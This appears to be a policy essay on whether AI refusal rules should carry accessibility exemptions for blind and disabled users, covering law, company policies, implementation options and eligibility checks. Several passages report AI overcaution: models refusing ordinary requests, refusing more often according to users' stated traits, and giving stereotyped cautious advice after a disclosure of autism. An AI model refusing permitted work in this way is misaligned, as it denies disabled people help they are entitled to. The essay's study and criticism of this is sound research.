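| AI Act: medical exception to the emotion ban | Vague: blind, deaf and autistic people appear only in the guidelines | Clear: inferring emotions at work and in education | Vague: possibly only makers and users of medical devices | Clear: strict necessity and no other use of the data | Vague: perhaps an expert opinion | Clear: no end date |
| FCC proposal of 2024 (not in force a year later) | Clear: people with speech or hearing disabilities | Clear: calls in an artificial voice | Clear: the disabled caller | Clear: no advertising and no charge to the person called | Missing | Clear: no end date |
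| California SB 1130 (vetoed) | Clear: anyone disabled under federal law | Vague: consumer glasses may not count as assistive technology | Clear: the disabled person | Vague: daily living or functional needs | Missing | Clear: no end date |
| New York courts' ban | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| European Data Protection Board statement | Missing: mentions disability aid only as a use | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
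| Illinois, Texas and Portland biometric laws | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| US duty of reasonable modification | Clear: anyone disabled under federal law | Vague: depends on the case | Vague: may not cover online businesses | Clear: reasonable, necessary and no fundamental alteration | Vague: depends on the request | Clear: no end date |

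## Is an exemption for disabled users better than a looser rule for everyone?

Sometimes it is better to relax a restriction for everyone, or to leave it unchanged, than to add an exemption for disabled people.

### Three ways to answer a complaint

Suppose an AI model refuses to read out letters because they often contain private information, and blind users complain. The developer has three options:

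- Add an exemption. The model reads letters to blind users and goes on refusing everyone else.
- Loosen the rule for everyone. The model reads any letter a user photographs, and the developer restricts only what worries it, such as an account that uploads thousands of letters a day.
- Keep the rule and offer another route. The app connects a blind user with a human assistant, who reads the letter to him.

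Many blind people already use human assistants. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,022 calls to Aira, a service that connects blind people with sighted assistants by video. Callers wanted help with things such as reading, shopping and social events. A human assistant can ask what the caller is trying to do, which makes human help valuable for people with unusual needs that general rules don't anticipate.

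But human assistants aren't always available, and they are a poor alternative when a privacy rule stops the AI from helping, since the caller has to show his letter to a stranger.

### The case for a looser rule

Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to the *Guardian* in August 2026 about the people who buy Meta's camera glasses from him. Most have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty, according to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026). One customer is practically illiterate and uses the glasses to read his letters and the small print on packets of tablets. An exemption for blind people would exclude him, but a looser rule would cover him without his having to tell anyone that he struggles to read.

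Changes made for one disabled person often help others. *Integrating Accommodation* (Emens, 2008) describes a conference speaker who shows an unreadable diagram. A man with a vision impairment asks her to describe it, and the rest of the audience sighs with relief. Emens ranks workplace adjustments by how many other people can use them. A person hired to read to a blind employee helps almost nobody else, a reading machine can help a colleague when it is not in use, and a ramp helps anyone with a suitcase or a pushchair. Some of those who benefit have impairments too mild to qualify under disability law.

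Zola (1989) argues in *Toward the Necessary Universalizing of a Disability Policy* that policies only for people with special needs are short-sighted, because everyone is at risk of becoming disabled. Disabilities also change. After a New York programme adapted disabled people's homes, about 40% of the clients' needs changed within a couple of years. An AI company that registered eligible people only once would soon have an inaccurate list.

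Zola's other argument is about cost. In the 1930s, planners of a Swedish housing area rejected lifts that would have raised rents by 3%. Fifty years later, inaccessible housing was costing Sweden an estimated 160 million kronor a year. An AI developer that allows descriptions of visible things from the start also saves money, because it doesn't have to build a system to check who is blind.

An exemption also burdens disabled users with disclosure. According to *Accommodation Discrimination*, an American law review article, people who ask for an adjustment must reveal intimate details about their health, and the process is so arduous that many never ask. Those who succeed hear remarks about "special" treatment from people who think they have exaggerated or faked their disabilities. *Fear of the Disability Con* (2024) describes the same suspicion of people who use disabled parking spaces, bring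 service dogs or go to the front of a queue. *Special Treatment Stigma in Higher Education* (2021), published in The Regulatory Review, points out that students can face stigma even when their university honours every adjustment. If everyone can have a face described, nobody has a reason to fake blindness to get a description, or to accuse someone else of faking it.

This research mostly concerns situations where other people can see who gets special treatment, such as a classroom where students notice who gets extra time. Other people need not know about a setting in an app, but the company does, and the information may affect the model's answers. Caleb Wohn and his colleagues at Virginia Tech found that chatbots gave overcautious, stereotyped advice when users disclosed that they were autistic, according to PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical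 advice*. Nobody has shown the same effect for blindness, but a blind woman who declares her disability to get a photograph described could also get overly cautious advice when she asks about a hiking trip.

It is unclear whether disabled people worry more than others about giving AI companies such information. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,070 AI users with disabilities and 665 without. Most of those who raised privacy concerns were disabled, according to the foundation's *Privacy Concerns*, but so were 62% of the people surveyed. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) draws on focus groups with 20 disabled people. The remark in its title suggests that a company shouldn't treat disclosure as a sign of trust, because people may disclose when they need the service.

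Some scholars think secrecy about disability is itself harmful. *Taking Disability Public* argues that laws designed to keep disability confidential often reinforce the idea that it is a "private, undesirable fact". That is a good reason to make disclosure safer, but it doesn't justify requiring people to disclose a disability to have a letter read aloud. Under a looser rule, people can still be open about their disabilities if they wish.

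Life can become much easier for disabled people when a special arrangement becomes a general one, as happened with remote work. A disabled writer for Common Dreams (2020) recalled how exhausting it was to persuade people to let her attend classes and meetings remotely. After the pandemic made remote work normal in most white-collar workplaces, she no longer had to fight for it.

### Where a looser rule would do harm

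Some AI outputs are harmless only while few people have them, unlike a ramp or, largely, remote attendance, which are harmless whoever uses them. A website loses nothing if a model solves a captcha for a blind woman opening an email account, but the captcha no longer keeps out bots if the model solves it for everyone. An exemption with a limit on use could give her the help she needs while the captcha still screens other visitors.

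One alternative is to allow the technology and punish people who misuse it. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends this for camera glasses, together with a comprehensive federal privacy law, and opposes special restrictions on the devices. Blind wearers would then not need to ask for an exemption. This approach works best when victims can find out what happened and who did it. A woman filmed in a changing room may never find out, and the owner of a bot network may be in another country.

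An exemption might also save a worthwhile rule. If blind people oppose a ban on camera glasses, legislators may abandon it, and everyone loses its protection. An exemption gives blind people less reason to object. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. California's legislature widened the exemption in its smart glasses bill before passing it, but there is no sign that this won any votes. In the Kindle dispute, blind readers' organisations rejected an exemption that required readers to register, which suggests that people may not accept a rule in return for an exemption they find demeaning.

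Another advantage of written exemptions is that they record why disabled people need access. Emens worries that if adjustments become popular because they benefit everyone, employers and courts may forget that the law exists to integrate disabled people and prevent discrimination. Similarly, a developer whose model describes faces for all users might end the feature after a scandal without considering who depends on it. The developer could guard against this by stating in its policy that blind users will keep their access if it tightens the general rule.

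### Objections to both

Some critics would reject both an exemption and a looser rule. Digital Trends' *Meta is building face recognition into your glasses* reports one of their main objections, that people in the street have no way to consent to being identified. This is a strong objection to naming strangers but a weak one to describing them, since people don't consent to being looked at either.

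Others fear that companies will use disabled people's needs to justify weakening safeguards for everyone. Aboulafia notes that Meta and makers of self-driving cars have promoted their products as especially helpful to disabled people despite the privacy risks. The White Hatter's *Accessibility Shouldn’t Be a Shield for Poor Technology Design & Privacy Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that smart glasses can change blind people's lives but argues that companies should face the same scrutiny as before.

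This danger is greatest when a company cites blind users to justify a feature and then gives it to everybody. A narrow exemption makes that harder, because the company has to say who gets the feature and what they may do with it. But it doesn't remove the danger, because once a company has built face recognition for blind people, it can switch it on for its other customers with little extra work.

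Aboulafia expects the public to blame disabled users, and this may have begun in Britain, where a week of news coverage in August 2026 called Meta's glasses "pervert glasses". Brassington wrote that his patients now worried that strangers would assume the worst of them. With an exemption, a blind wearer could answer an accusation, but only by disclosing her disability.

Developers worry that they will be blamed for wrong answers. A misread medicine label could lead to a lawsuit, while a refusal to read it seldom makes the news. The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives them some reason to worry, because users evidently can't be relied on to notice errors. Although GPT-4o made frequent errors, participants chose one of the two lowest trust ratings for only 26 of the 446 diary entries they rated. One man discovered a mistake only when the wrong seat number caused confusion as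 he boarded a plane.

Refusing doesn't remove the danger, though, because a man who can't get the label read may guess the dose, and the developer will never hear about it. The risk of error also varies by task. About 92% of the model's opening descriptions contained nothing false, which was much better than its record with text. A developer can therefore make the model cautious about doses while still letting it describe someone's smile.

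### A test of three questions

None of the three options is best for every restriction. A developer or legislator could choose between them by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the rule withhold something that non-disabled people get unaided? If not, there is no case for an accessibility exemption, though the rule may be a bad one for other reasons.
2. Would giving it to everyone cause serious harm? If not, loosen the rule for everyone.
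3. Does the harm grow with the number of people who have it? If a few users would do little damage and millions would do a lot, write an exemption. If a single user could do catastrophic damage, keep the rule and look for another route for disabled people.

The first question keeps exemptions tied to disability. Without it, any user who badly wanted a restricted answer could ask for special treatment. It can exclude disabled people who need information that others never do. For example, a woman with diabetes might ask how much insulin would be dangerous, and a model might refuse because it suspects that she wants to harm herself. She has no claim to an exemption under the test, because non-disabled people don't get this information unaided. The refusal may still be wrong, but the remedy is for the model to handle medical questions better for everyone.

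The second question comes before the third because an exemption has drawbacks that a looser rule avoids, including disclosure and checks. Only a serious harm can justify imposing them. A nervous company could call almost any harm serious, so a stricter standard is useful. Bardon (2023) offers one in *Without Exemptions*, a philosophical argument about religious and cultural exemptions. If a rule's demands aren't neutral between ways of life, they must be necessary to achieve the rule's aim, and that aim must be important enough to justify the burden. For instance, if a developer can protect privacy by deleting pictures after the model answers, the model doesn't need to refuse to read letters.

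Bardon would stop at the second question in religious cases. She would apply a rule to everyone if it passes her tests and change it for everyone if it fails. She thinks any police officer should be free to wear a turban, because a uniform works just as well with one, but no motorcyclist should ride without a helmet. She does accept medical exemptions, such as excusing people with weak immune systems from compulsory vaccination. A blind person is more like those patients than like the motorcyclist, because blindness is a physical condition, not an objection to the rule.

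The third question explains why copyright law has an exemption for accessible books. Sighted people can read a printed novel unaided. Free copies for everyone would ruin the market, but free copies for a small group of blind readers do publishers little harm. The answer to all three questions is yes, and Congress created an exemption. The reasoning depends on the group staying small, so it fails if the definition of disability covers a quarter of the population or if people without disabilities can easily pass as members.

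### A letter and a biological weapon

For the rule against reading letters, the answer to the first question is yes, because sighted people read their own post unaided. The rule fails the test at the second question because reading letters to everyone would do little harm. The model can't tell whose letter is in the photograph, but a sighted thief can read a stolen letter without its help. A criminal with thousands of letters might save some time by using the model, but the developer could prevent that by limiting volume. The developer should therefore loosen the rule for all users, which would also let Brassington's customer have his letters read.

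A request for instructions for making a biological weapon shouldn't qualify for an accessibility exemption, because sighted people can't get those instructions by looking either. A user's disability shouldn't change how the AI responds to such a request.

A harder case is a blind biologist who asks a model to read aloud a published paper that contains dangerous details. Her sighted colleagues can read it, so the answer to the first question is now yes. But one malicious person might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a model that read such papers to anyone who claimed to be blind would hardly be safer than one that read them to everyone. The developer should keep the rule. Her laboratory knows who she is and can provide someone to read the paper to her, or she can use an ordinary screen reader.

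## How could a refusal policy contain an accessibility exemption?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already adjusts its restrictions for some groups, such as security researchers and government agencies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an exemption for disabled people. A developer could put one in any of several places, and the choice affects who benefits and how easily others can misuse it.

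### What the policies say now

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave, ranks every instruction. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank second, followed by instructions from operators (OpenAI calls them developers) and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the context of a conversation can override them.

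In the October 2025 version, the rules on privacy and copyright are root rules, and the rules against erotica and against speaking in anything but a preset voice are system rules. An operator that serves blind people therefore cannot lift any of the four. OpenAI gives the example of an operator that tells the model it is a library assistant and may output any book in full. The model is supposed to refuse anyway. It would also refuse if the operator were a library for the blind, even if section 121 allowed the library to make the copy.

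One root rule in OpenAI's Model Spec permits much of what an accessibility exemption would, without mentioning disability. It lets the model translate, summarise or reformat restricted material that the user has supplied, because someone who already has the material gains little from a new version. For example, the model may turn a user's alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The same reasoning applies when a blind man supplies a photograph of his tax letter or of a page from a novel. But the rule doesn't mention reading aloud or describing pictures, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

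OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and never to ask users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse. It is stricter when a user's claim would unlock restricted content. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks for political arguments that would change his mind. The model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise a user could pose as someone else to get propaganda aimed at that person. By that logic, saying "I am blind" could affect how a model applies a guideline but could not lift a root rule.

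OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later changes to the Model Spec, including principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and guidance on false premises in August 2026, but do not mention disability.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, one of its two main rule documents, covers what customers may do. The version discussed here took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It mentions disability only to forbid discriminating against disabled people or exploiting them. It bans using Claude to track people by facial recognition without their consent, to produce sexually explicit content, or to get around other platforms' guardrails, which probably include captchas.

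Anthropic's policy also bans systems that infer people's emotions, "except for medical or safety reasons". The EU's AI Act has the same exception, but its ban applies only at work and in education, and OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 have the same limit. Anthropic's ban has no such limit. An app built on Claude could tell a blind man that his date is smiling, but its operator might need the medical exception, or the date's agreement, for the app to tell him that she seems bored.

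The same policy shows that Anthropic can make exemptions for particular groups. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that adjust the safeguards on their work. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers to suit their public mission. The policy describes no equivalent for blind people or the organisations that serve them.

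The other document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), describes how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, which usually can't verify what users say about themselves, to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for that whole group. Operators can widen or narrow Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and can tell it to trust users more. Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw.

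The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI contains a general exception. Google may allow otherwise forbidden uses for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The exception resembles fair use and is similarly unpredictable. A blind user could argue that it covers her, but she can't know beforehand whether Google would agree.

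### Letting the model weigh what the user says

The simplest exemption is a sentence in the developer's guidance, such as "take a user's stated disability into account". The man at dinner uploads his photograph and writes that he is blind. The model receives the photograph, his claim and any instructions from the company, but no evidence that the claim is true. Its training determines whether the claim changes the answer.

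Anthropic's exercise of imagining everyone who might send a message can help a developer decide when to rely on a user's unsupported claim of disability. Suppose 1,000 people say they are blind and ask who is smiling in a photograph, and 900 of them are lying. The lies do no harm, because those 900 can already see the photograph. If 1,000 people say they are blind and ask for the solution to a captcha, and 900 of them are running bots, the exemption mostly helps the bot operators. People do use false claims to get content that a model would otherwise refuse, so a developer should rely on an unsupported claim only when a lie would gain little.

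Experiments show that what users say about themselves can change refusals, though not always in their favour. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of imaginary users before asking it for restricted information. The model refused more often when the user was young, female or Asian American, and the user's favourite football team also made a difference. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara found that Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of ordinary test questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with less than 4% without a biography.

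Both studies used old models and neither tested blindness, but they still give a reason to worry that a model might respond to "I am blind" with more caution instead of more help. Earlier work cited in *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) found that telling a model to answer as a certain kind of person can also trigger refusals, including on visual tasks.

Models also have trouble with context in general. For *CASE-Bench* (2025), Sun, Zhan and colleagues asked more than 2,000 people whether a model should answer risky requests in various contexts. The context strongly influenced people's judgements, but models, especially commercial ones, often refused in contexts that people considered safe.

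Testing directly whether a user's statement that they are blind changes a model's answers would be fairly easy. Researchers could take a few hundred photographs and questions, ask each question with and without "I am blind", and count refusals and errors. They should also try an irrelevant statement, such as "I am left-handed", since any extra sentence might change the answer.

When this kind of exemption fails, it is hard to find out why. The developer is responsible for the training, but nobody decided to refuse this man. The next user may get a different answer to the same question.

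### Giving an operator wider permissions

A developer could instead approve certain operators, much as copyright law relies on authorized entities. Be My Eyes, for instance, would apply to the developer, explain whom it serves and agree to conditions. The developer would then let Be My Eyes use its instructions to permit specific responses that the model would otherwise refuse. At the start of each conversation, Be My Eyes would tell the model that the app's users are blind and want people described, so a user could send a picture without having to disclose anything.

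Models can learn to follow permissions of this kind. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues trained a model to follow a written description of what it may produce, so an operator can change the description without retraining the model. But the developer has to approve each operator, because if any operator could unlock restricted content by writing that its users are blind, that statement would be no better evidence than a user's own claim.

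In OpenAI's scheme, an operator's instruction can't override a root or system rule, so OpenAI would have to write the exception into the rule itself. For example, it could state that the rule against reproducing books doesn't apply to operators it has approved as libraries for print-disabled readers.

This arrangement gives sighted users of the operator's app the same permissions as blind users, and it gives no permissions to blind people who use other products. It can also fail without warning if someone edits the operator's instructions. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that an unauthorised change to the instructions for xAI's Grok model led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. An equally small edit could delete an accessibility permission, and sighted staff might not notice.

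When a developer approves an operator for an exemption, responsibility is clearer than when the model relies on a user's word, because the operator has accepted conditions and the developer can withdraw its approval. But the two could still blame each other. When Be My AI stopped describing faces in 2023, Be My Eyes said that both it and OpenAI had to follow "an emerging patchwork of national and international laws". The agreement between developer and operator should specify who answers a user's complaint.

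### Putting a flag on the account

A yes-or-no flag would help people who use general products, such as Meta's glasses. The user establishes eligibility once, and the company sets the flag. Whenever that person starts a conversation, the company adds a line to the model's instructions. The line should state the permission, for example "this user may have captchas solved, up to ten a day", and leave out the disability. That way, the model can't stereotype the user based on a diagnosis when giving advice about, for example, a hiking trip.

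Companies already have most of the mechanisms an accessibility exemption would need. OpenAI explains that system rules can vary with "characteristics of the user (e.g., age)", and it already has separate principles for users under 18. Anthropic's verification programmes change the safeguards for approved applicants. Anthropic also introduced biometric identity checks for consumer accounts in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*. However, an identity check doesn't establish whether someone is blind.

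An account flag can give the exemption to the wrong person when people share, sell or lose control of an account. It excludes anyone who can't prove eligibility or doesn't want a company to know about their disability, and it doesn't carry over to another company's product. But the company has a record of whom it approved and what they received. It can investigate abuse by one user without cutting off the others, as Bookshare does, and it can't easily deny responsibility for a wrongful rejection.

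### Running a separate setting for accessibility products

Permissions in the instructions can't undo a filter that blurs faces. The developer has to change the filter, either for everyone or in a separate version of the service that only approved accessibility products can use.

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the standing instructions for that model, describes Fable and Claude Mythos 5.1 as sharing the same underlying model. Fable has extra safety measures and is generally available, while Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. A developer could likewise offer its ordinary model to accessibility products with only the face filter switched off.

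A developer could also train a specialised model. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, note that the constitution applies to Anthropic's "mainline, general-purpose models", so a specialised one could follow different rules. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest training models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. This could teach a model when to read a letter aloud in full and when to warn the user first that others might overhear.

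The main danger of a specialised model is that it becomes outdated. Between February and August 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and several other models from ChatGPT. A company that replaces its models this often might not rebuild a special version for a small group each time, which would leave blind users with an old model that misreads more labels. Giving them the ordinary model with a different filter setting avoids most of this problem.

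The developer controls everything here, so it is accountable. But outsiders can't see the filters, and a user who gets a refusal can't tell whether a setting has changed.

For restrictions that need an exemption, approved operators seem the best starting point, because they know their users and no individual has to prove anything to the developer. The developer must make its filters match the permission. Flags for people who use general products could come later, once there is a decent way to check eligibility.

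### Which restrictions need an exemption?

Many restrictions need a looser rule instead. The table applies the three questions from the previous section.

| What the user wants | Do others get it unaided? | Serious harm if everyone had it? | Does the harm grow with numbers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a face | Yes | No | – | Looser rule |
| A private document read aloud | Yes | No, with limits on volume | – | Looser rule |
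| A description of a sexual image of adults | Yes | No, for adult users | – | Looser rule for adults |
| A page of a copyrighted book read aloud | Yes | No | – | Looser rule |
| A whole book converted from the user's copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exemption |
| A captcha solved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exemption with a daily limit |
| A copy of the user's own lost voice | Yes | Yes, if nobody checks whose voice it is | Yes | Exemption |

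For face descriptions, a developer could instruct the model to describe any visible feature of a person to any user, without naming the person. Users would not need to provide proof or register.

Sexual images are less straightforward because the model can't tell whether the person shown agreed to share the picture. But a user who has the picture can usually see it already, so a description adds little to the harm, and permission to describe it should depend on the user's age rather than their eyesight. The ban on sexual content involving children should stay absolute, and the model should refuse when it can't tell whether the person pictured is an adult.

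Copyrighted text appears twice in the table because the amount matters. Reading a page aloud doesn't replace anything a publisher sells, but a clean digital file of a borrowed novel could replace a sale.

A captcha exemption is more difficult than the others because the captcha belongs to a website, and the AI developer has no authority to waive it. A developer could stop its own model from refusing, but the website could still block the blind user for breaking its terms. The Librarian of Congress can lift publishers' digital locks because Congress gave the Librarian that power. Without a similar law, an AI developer would need the website's agreement.

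A safeguard against voice fraud can create the need for an exemption. Someone might copy another person's voice to deceive a relative or a bank. A company can largely prevent this by asking the user to read out a random sentence and comparing it with the recordings to be copied. This check lets people safely copy their own voices, but a woman who has already lost her speech to motor neurone disease can't read the sentence aloud. The company can't drop the check for everyone, so she needs an exemption from it.

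### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration, not any company's policy. It assumes the general rule lets people copy their own voice after a live check.

A refusal policy could include an exemption for copying a voice from old recordings. It would apply to people who cannot speak well enough to pass the live check because of a disability, illness or medical treatment. The model could copy such a person's own voice from existing recordings and use it to speak words the person chooses. The person could use the exemption directly or ask a helper to do so, and approved operators could provide the service, including for profit. Nobody could use the voice for advertising, telephone sales or impersonating someone else. The operator would have to add an inaudible mark that identifies the account, and could not use the recordings for anything else. The person's own statement would be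 enough to establish the disability, but before releasing the voice the operator would have to confirm, within 72 hours, that the recordings are of that person. The exemption would not expire. The developer would review it every year and could widen it, and before replacing a model would have to make sure that existing voices will still work.

The definition of who qualifies follows section 121, which describes eligible people by what they cannot do. A list of diagnoses would leave out someone who lost their voice after throat surgery.

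The permission covers only the person's own voice, because that is all they need to be on equal terms with people who can speak. A looser wording, such as "a voice that suits the user", would let someone copy an actor's voice.

The clause lets a helper act on a disabled person's behalf, an idea taken from the Marrakesh Treaty, which allows a caregiver to make an accessible copy. It also names operators, which avoids a gap in the American e-book exemption, where people may bypass copy protection but nobody may supply them with the tools to do it. Unlike section 121, the clause covers businesses, so its conditions must provide the grounds for trust that nonprofit status provides in copyright law.

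The ban on advertising and telephone sales comes from the FCC's 2024 proposal on artificial voices. The identifying mark, modelled on the names hidden in Bookshare's files, would let the operator trace a fraudulent recording to an account.

The rule on proof draws on telephone relay services, whose guest procedure showed the danger of letting people use a service before checking them. A fraudster with a copied voice might need only one call, so the check has to come first. Consumer groups wanted the same 72-hour deadline for relay users. The FCC thought relay companies already had enough reason to hurry, but an AI company would have less, because it would earn very little from the few people who need this service. Confirming whose voice is on an old recording is still the weakest part of the clause, since a fraudster could submit recordings of the victim.

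The clause has no end date, like section 121, and would be reviewed regularly, since regular reviews improved the e-book exemption. A review could add to the clause but not let it lapse. In OpenAI's scheme, the clause would have to be a system rule, with the same rank as the rule on preset voices, because operators and users cannot override that rule.

### Measuring whether it works

A developer should measure refusals on disabled users' real requests, with their consent. Simulated users would be cheaper, but Chen's experiments suggest that they would give misleading results. Chen gave three leading models of 2026 descriptions of 56 real people with low vision and asked the models to read ever smaller print as each person would. The models mostly copied the eye-chart result in the description. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped reading within one line of that result for 50 of the 56 people. The real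 people's reading often differed from their eye-chart results. People with damage to the centre of the retina may recognise single letters but fail to read sentences of the same size, and all three models overestimated what these people could read.

GPT-4o abstained on 10.8% of answerable questions in the diary study. To detect reliably that an exemption had halved that rate, a developer would need a manageable sample of roughly 400 questions before the change and 400 after it. The sample would have to be larger if a few people asked most of the questions, because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. The developer should also count false answers, since a model that guesses at an unreadable label lowers the refusal rate but makes the service more dangerous.

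Automated tests can check more cases between these studies. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave. The researchers used software to generate requests for each statement and a language model to grade the answers, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20% between developers. A developer could test an accessibility clause the same way whenever it releases a model. Half the requests should fall just outside the clause, such as a request to copy a celebrity's voice, to check that the model doesn't apply the exemption too broadly.

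Misuse is harder to count because successful impostors go undetected. For the voice clause, the developer could record complaints from people whose voices had been copied, and investigate a random sample of accounts as well as the suspicious ones. It should report the misuse it finds per thousand voices and decide in advance what rate would justify tighter checks, because otherwise a single well-publicised fraud could end the exemption.

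Appeals can reveal mistakes that both kinds of test miss. A developer should track how many users appeal, how long they wait and how often it reverses the refusal. Frequent reversals would mean the clause or the training needs work. A low number of appeals would not prove success, since many disabled people never ask for adjustments when the process is difficult. Anthropic invites users to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful", which doesn't obviously include a refusal to read a letter. Developers would get better evidence from a button that screen readers could find, labelled "this refusal blocked my access".

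Publishing these figures would let outsiders check them. GovAI notes that system cards routinely describe filters and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but that companies' safety frameworks have focused on catastrophic risks. Wrongful refusals of disabled users are easy to leave out of both. Anthropic promises in its constitution to be open, for example in system cards, about how Claude's behaviour differs from what the company intended. A table of refusal rates for blind users would be a reasonable way to keep that promise.

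## How could eligibility be verified?

If a model describes faces and reads letters for everyone, nobody has to prove a disability to get that help. Proof matters for exemptions such as solving captchas, converting whole books and recreating a lost voice, because an impostor could do real damage with them. Any check will turn away some eligible people and let in some impostors. Stricter checks usually let in fewer impostors, but they turn away more eligible people and collect more information about everyone who applies.

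### Taking the user's word

With self-declaration, the company has only the user's word that they are eligible, so anyone who claims the exemption gets it, including people who lie.

American law relies on self-declaration for service dogs. If the reason for a dog isn't obvious, shop staff may ask whether the customer needs it because of a disability and what task it performs. They may not ask what the disability is or demand papers. People with real service dogs can easily answer the question about the task, but someone with a pet has to invent an answer. Staff may also remove a dog that is out of control, even if the owner is disabled. Since 2021, airlines have also been able to require a federal form on which the passenger vouches for the dog's health, behaviour and training. The form is still a self-declaration, but lying on it is a crime.

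Even a tick box can discourage eligible people. In Doron Dorfman's interviews for *Fear of the Disability Con*, a woman who had used a wheelchair since childhood said she delayed getting a service dog for years because someone else might need it more. A graduate student with chronic pain said she first had to ask herself whether she accepted the label "disabled". A company would probably reach more of these people if its form asked "Do you have trouble solving picture puzzles?" instead of "Are you disabled?"

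### Asking a professional or another organisation

Bookshare's *Proof of Disability Form* (2024), the certificate that lets someone join the online library, requires the applicant's name, address, telephone number, email address and date of birth. A professional also marks the kind of disability, so the library learns much more than whether the applicant qualifies.

Bookshare accepts certificates from many kinds of professionals, including ophthalmologists, registered nurses, librarians and classroom teachers. The Florida Division of Blind Services' *Eligibility Policy* lists doctors, optometrists, nurses and therapists among the National Library Service's "competent authorities". People with a temporary disability can get the service temporarily, so a certificate may need an end date.

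A long list of approved certifiers helps people who can't easily see a specialist, but it also makes mistaken or overly generous certificates more likely. Some eligible people will still not get a certificate. For example, a man who lost his sight in his seventies may not want to pay for an appointment to prove it.

Someone who has already proved a disability elsewhere shouldn't have to do it again. Bookshare's *How do I submit a Proof of Disability?* lets applicants give their membership details from the National Library Service or Learning Ally, an audiobook charity, instead of a new certificate. Checking a Learning Ally membership can take two to four business days, according to Bookshare's *How do I submit my Learning Ally information as Proof of Disability?*

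An AI company could accept Bookshare membership in the same way, without seeing a medical form. But it would inherit Bookshare's mistakes, and Bookshare's members may not be the same people who need an exemption. A dyslexic member qualifies for accessible books but can still see the traffic lights in a captcha. A woman who can't speak but reads easily would have no reason to join a library for people with print disabilities, so she couldn't use membership to show that she qualifies for the voice exemption.

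### A government card

The European Disability Card will let disabled people show their status when they visit another EU country. The directive that created it took effect on 4 December 2024. Member states have until 5 June 2027 to write it into national law and must apply it from 5 June 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing the European Disability Card and the European Parking Card*. A second directive extends the card to non-EU citizens who live legally in a member state, according to the European Commission's *Directive (EU) 2024/2842*.

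The card will be free and come in physical and digital versions, though the European Disability Forum's *The European Disability Card* notes that the form of the digital version is still undecided. It also notes that countries don't have to create new advantages for cardholders. An AI company could choose to accept the card, but the directive wouldn't require it to.

A disability card can spare people an awkward conversation, and a member of Autism-Europe welcomed being able "to prove our invisible disability without having to explain". It would also be harder to fake than a form from a teacher. But each country decides who counts as disabled, so the same person might qualify for a card in one country but not another. The company would also see the holder's name and photograph, which it doesn't need. If the card shows only that someone is disabled, the company can't tell whether that person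 is blind or uses a wheelchair.

### Signals from a device

A company could also look for signs of disability in how someone uses a phone. Apple and Google let an app detect whether a screen reader is running. Web browsers generally don't give websites this information, partly because it would reveal a disability to every site a person visits.

Detecting a screen reader needs no form, but it is a poor test of eligibility. Anyone can switch on an iPhone's screen reader in a few seconds, and a bot can imitate one. People with low vision who enlarge the text instead would fail the test, as would most people who can't speak. Detection also collects information about disability from people who never agreed to share it. It would be better used to tell people who have a screen reader on that the exemption exists, so they can decide whether to apply.

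### Proving eligibility without a name

A digital credential can show that someone is eligible without revealing who they are. Suppose a blind woman wants an AI agent to solve captchas for her, and her library for the blind already knows she qualifies.

1. Issue. The library writes a short statement, such as "the holder qualifies for captcha help until March", and signs it. A digital signature is a number that the library computes with a secret key and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody alters the statement, the signature no longer fits.

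2. Storage. The woman's phone creates a secret key of its own inside a chip that won't export it. The library puts the matching public key in the statement before signing. A thief who copies the file can't use it without the phone.

3. Proof. The AI company sends her phone a random number, and the phone signs it to show that it holds the secret key. In the simplest design, the phone also sends the library's statement. That contains no name, but it is identical every time, so two companies could compare records and work out that they have the same customer. The library can prevent this by issuing a batch of statements that each work once, though the library itself could still recognise them. A zero-knowledge proof solves both problems. The phone computes a proof that it holds a validly signed statement, and the company can check the proof without seeing the statement or the signature.

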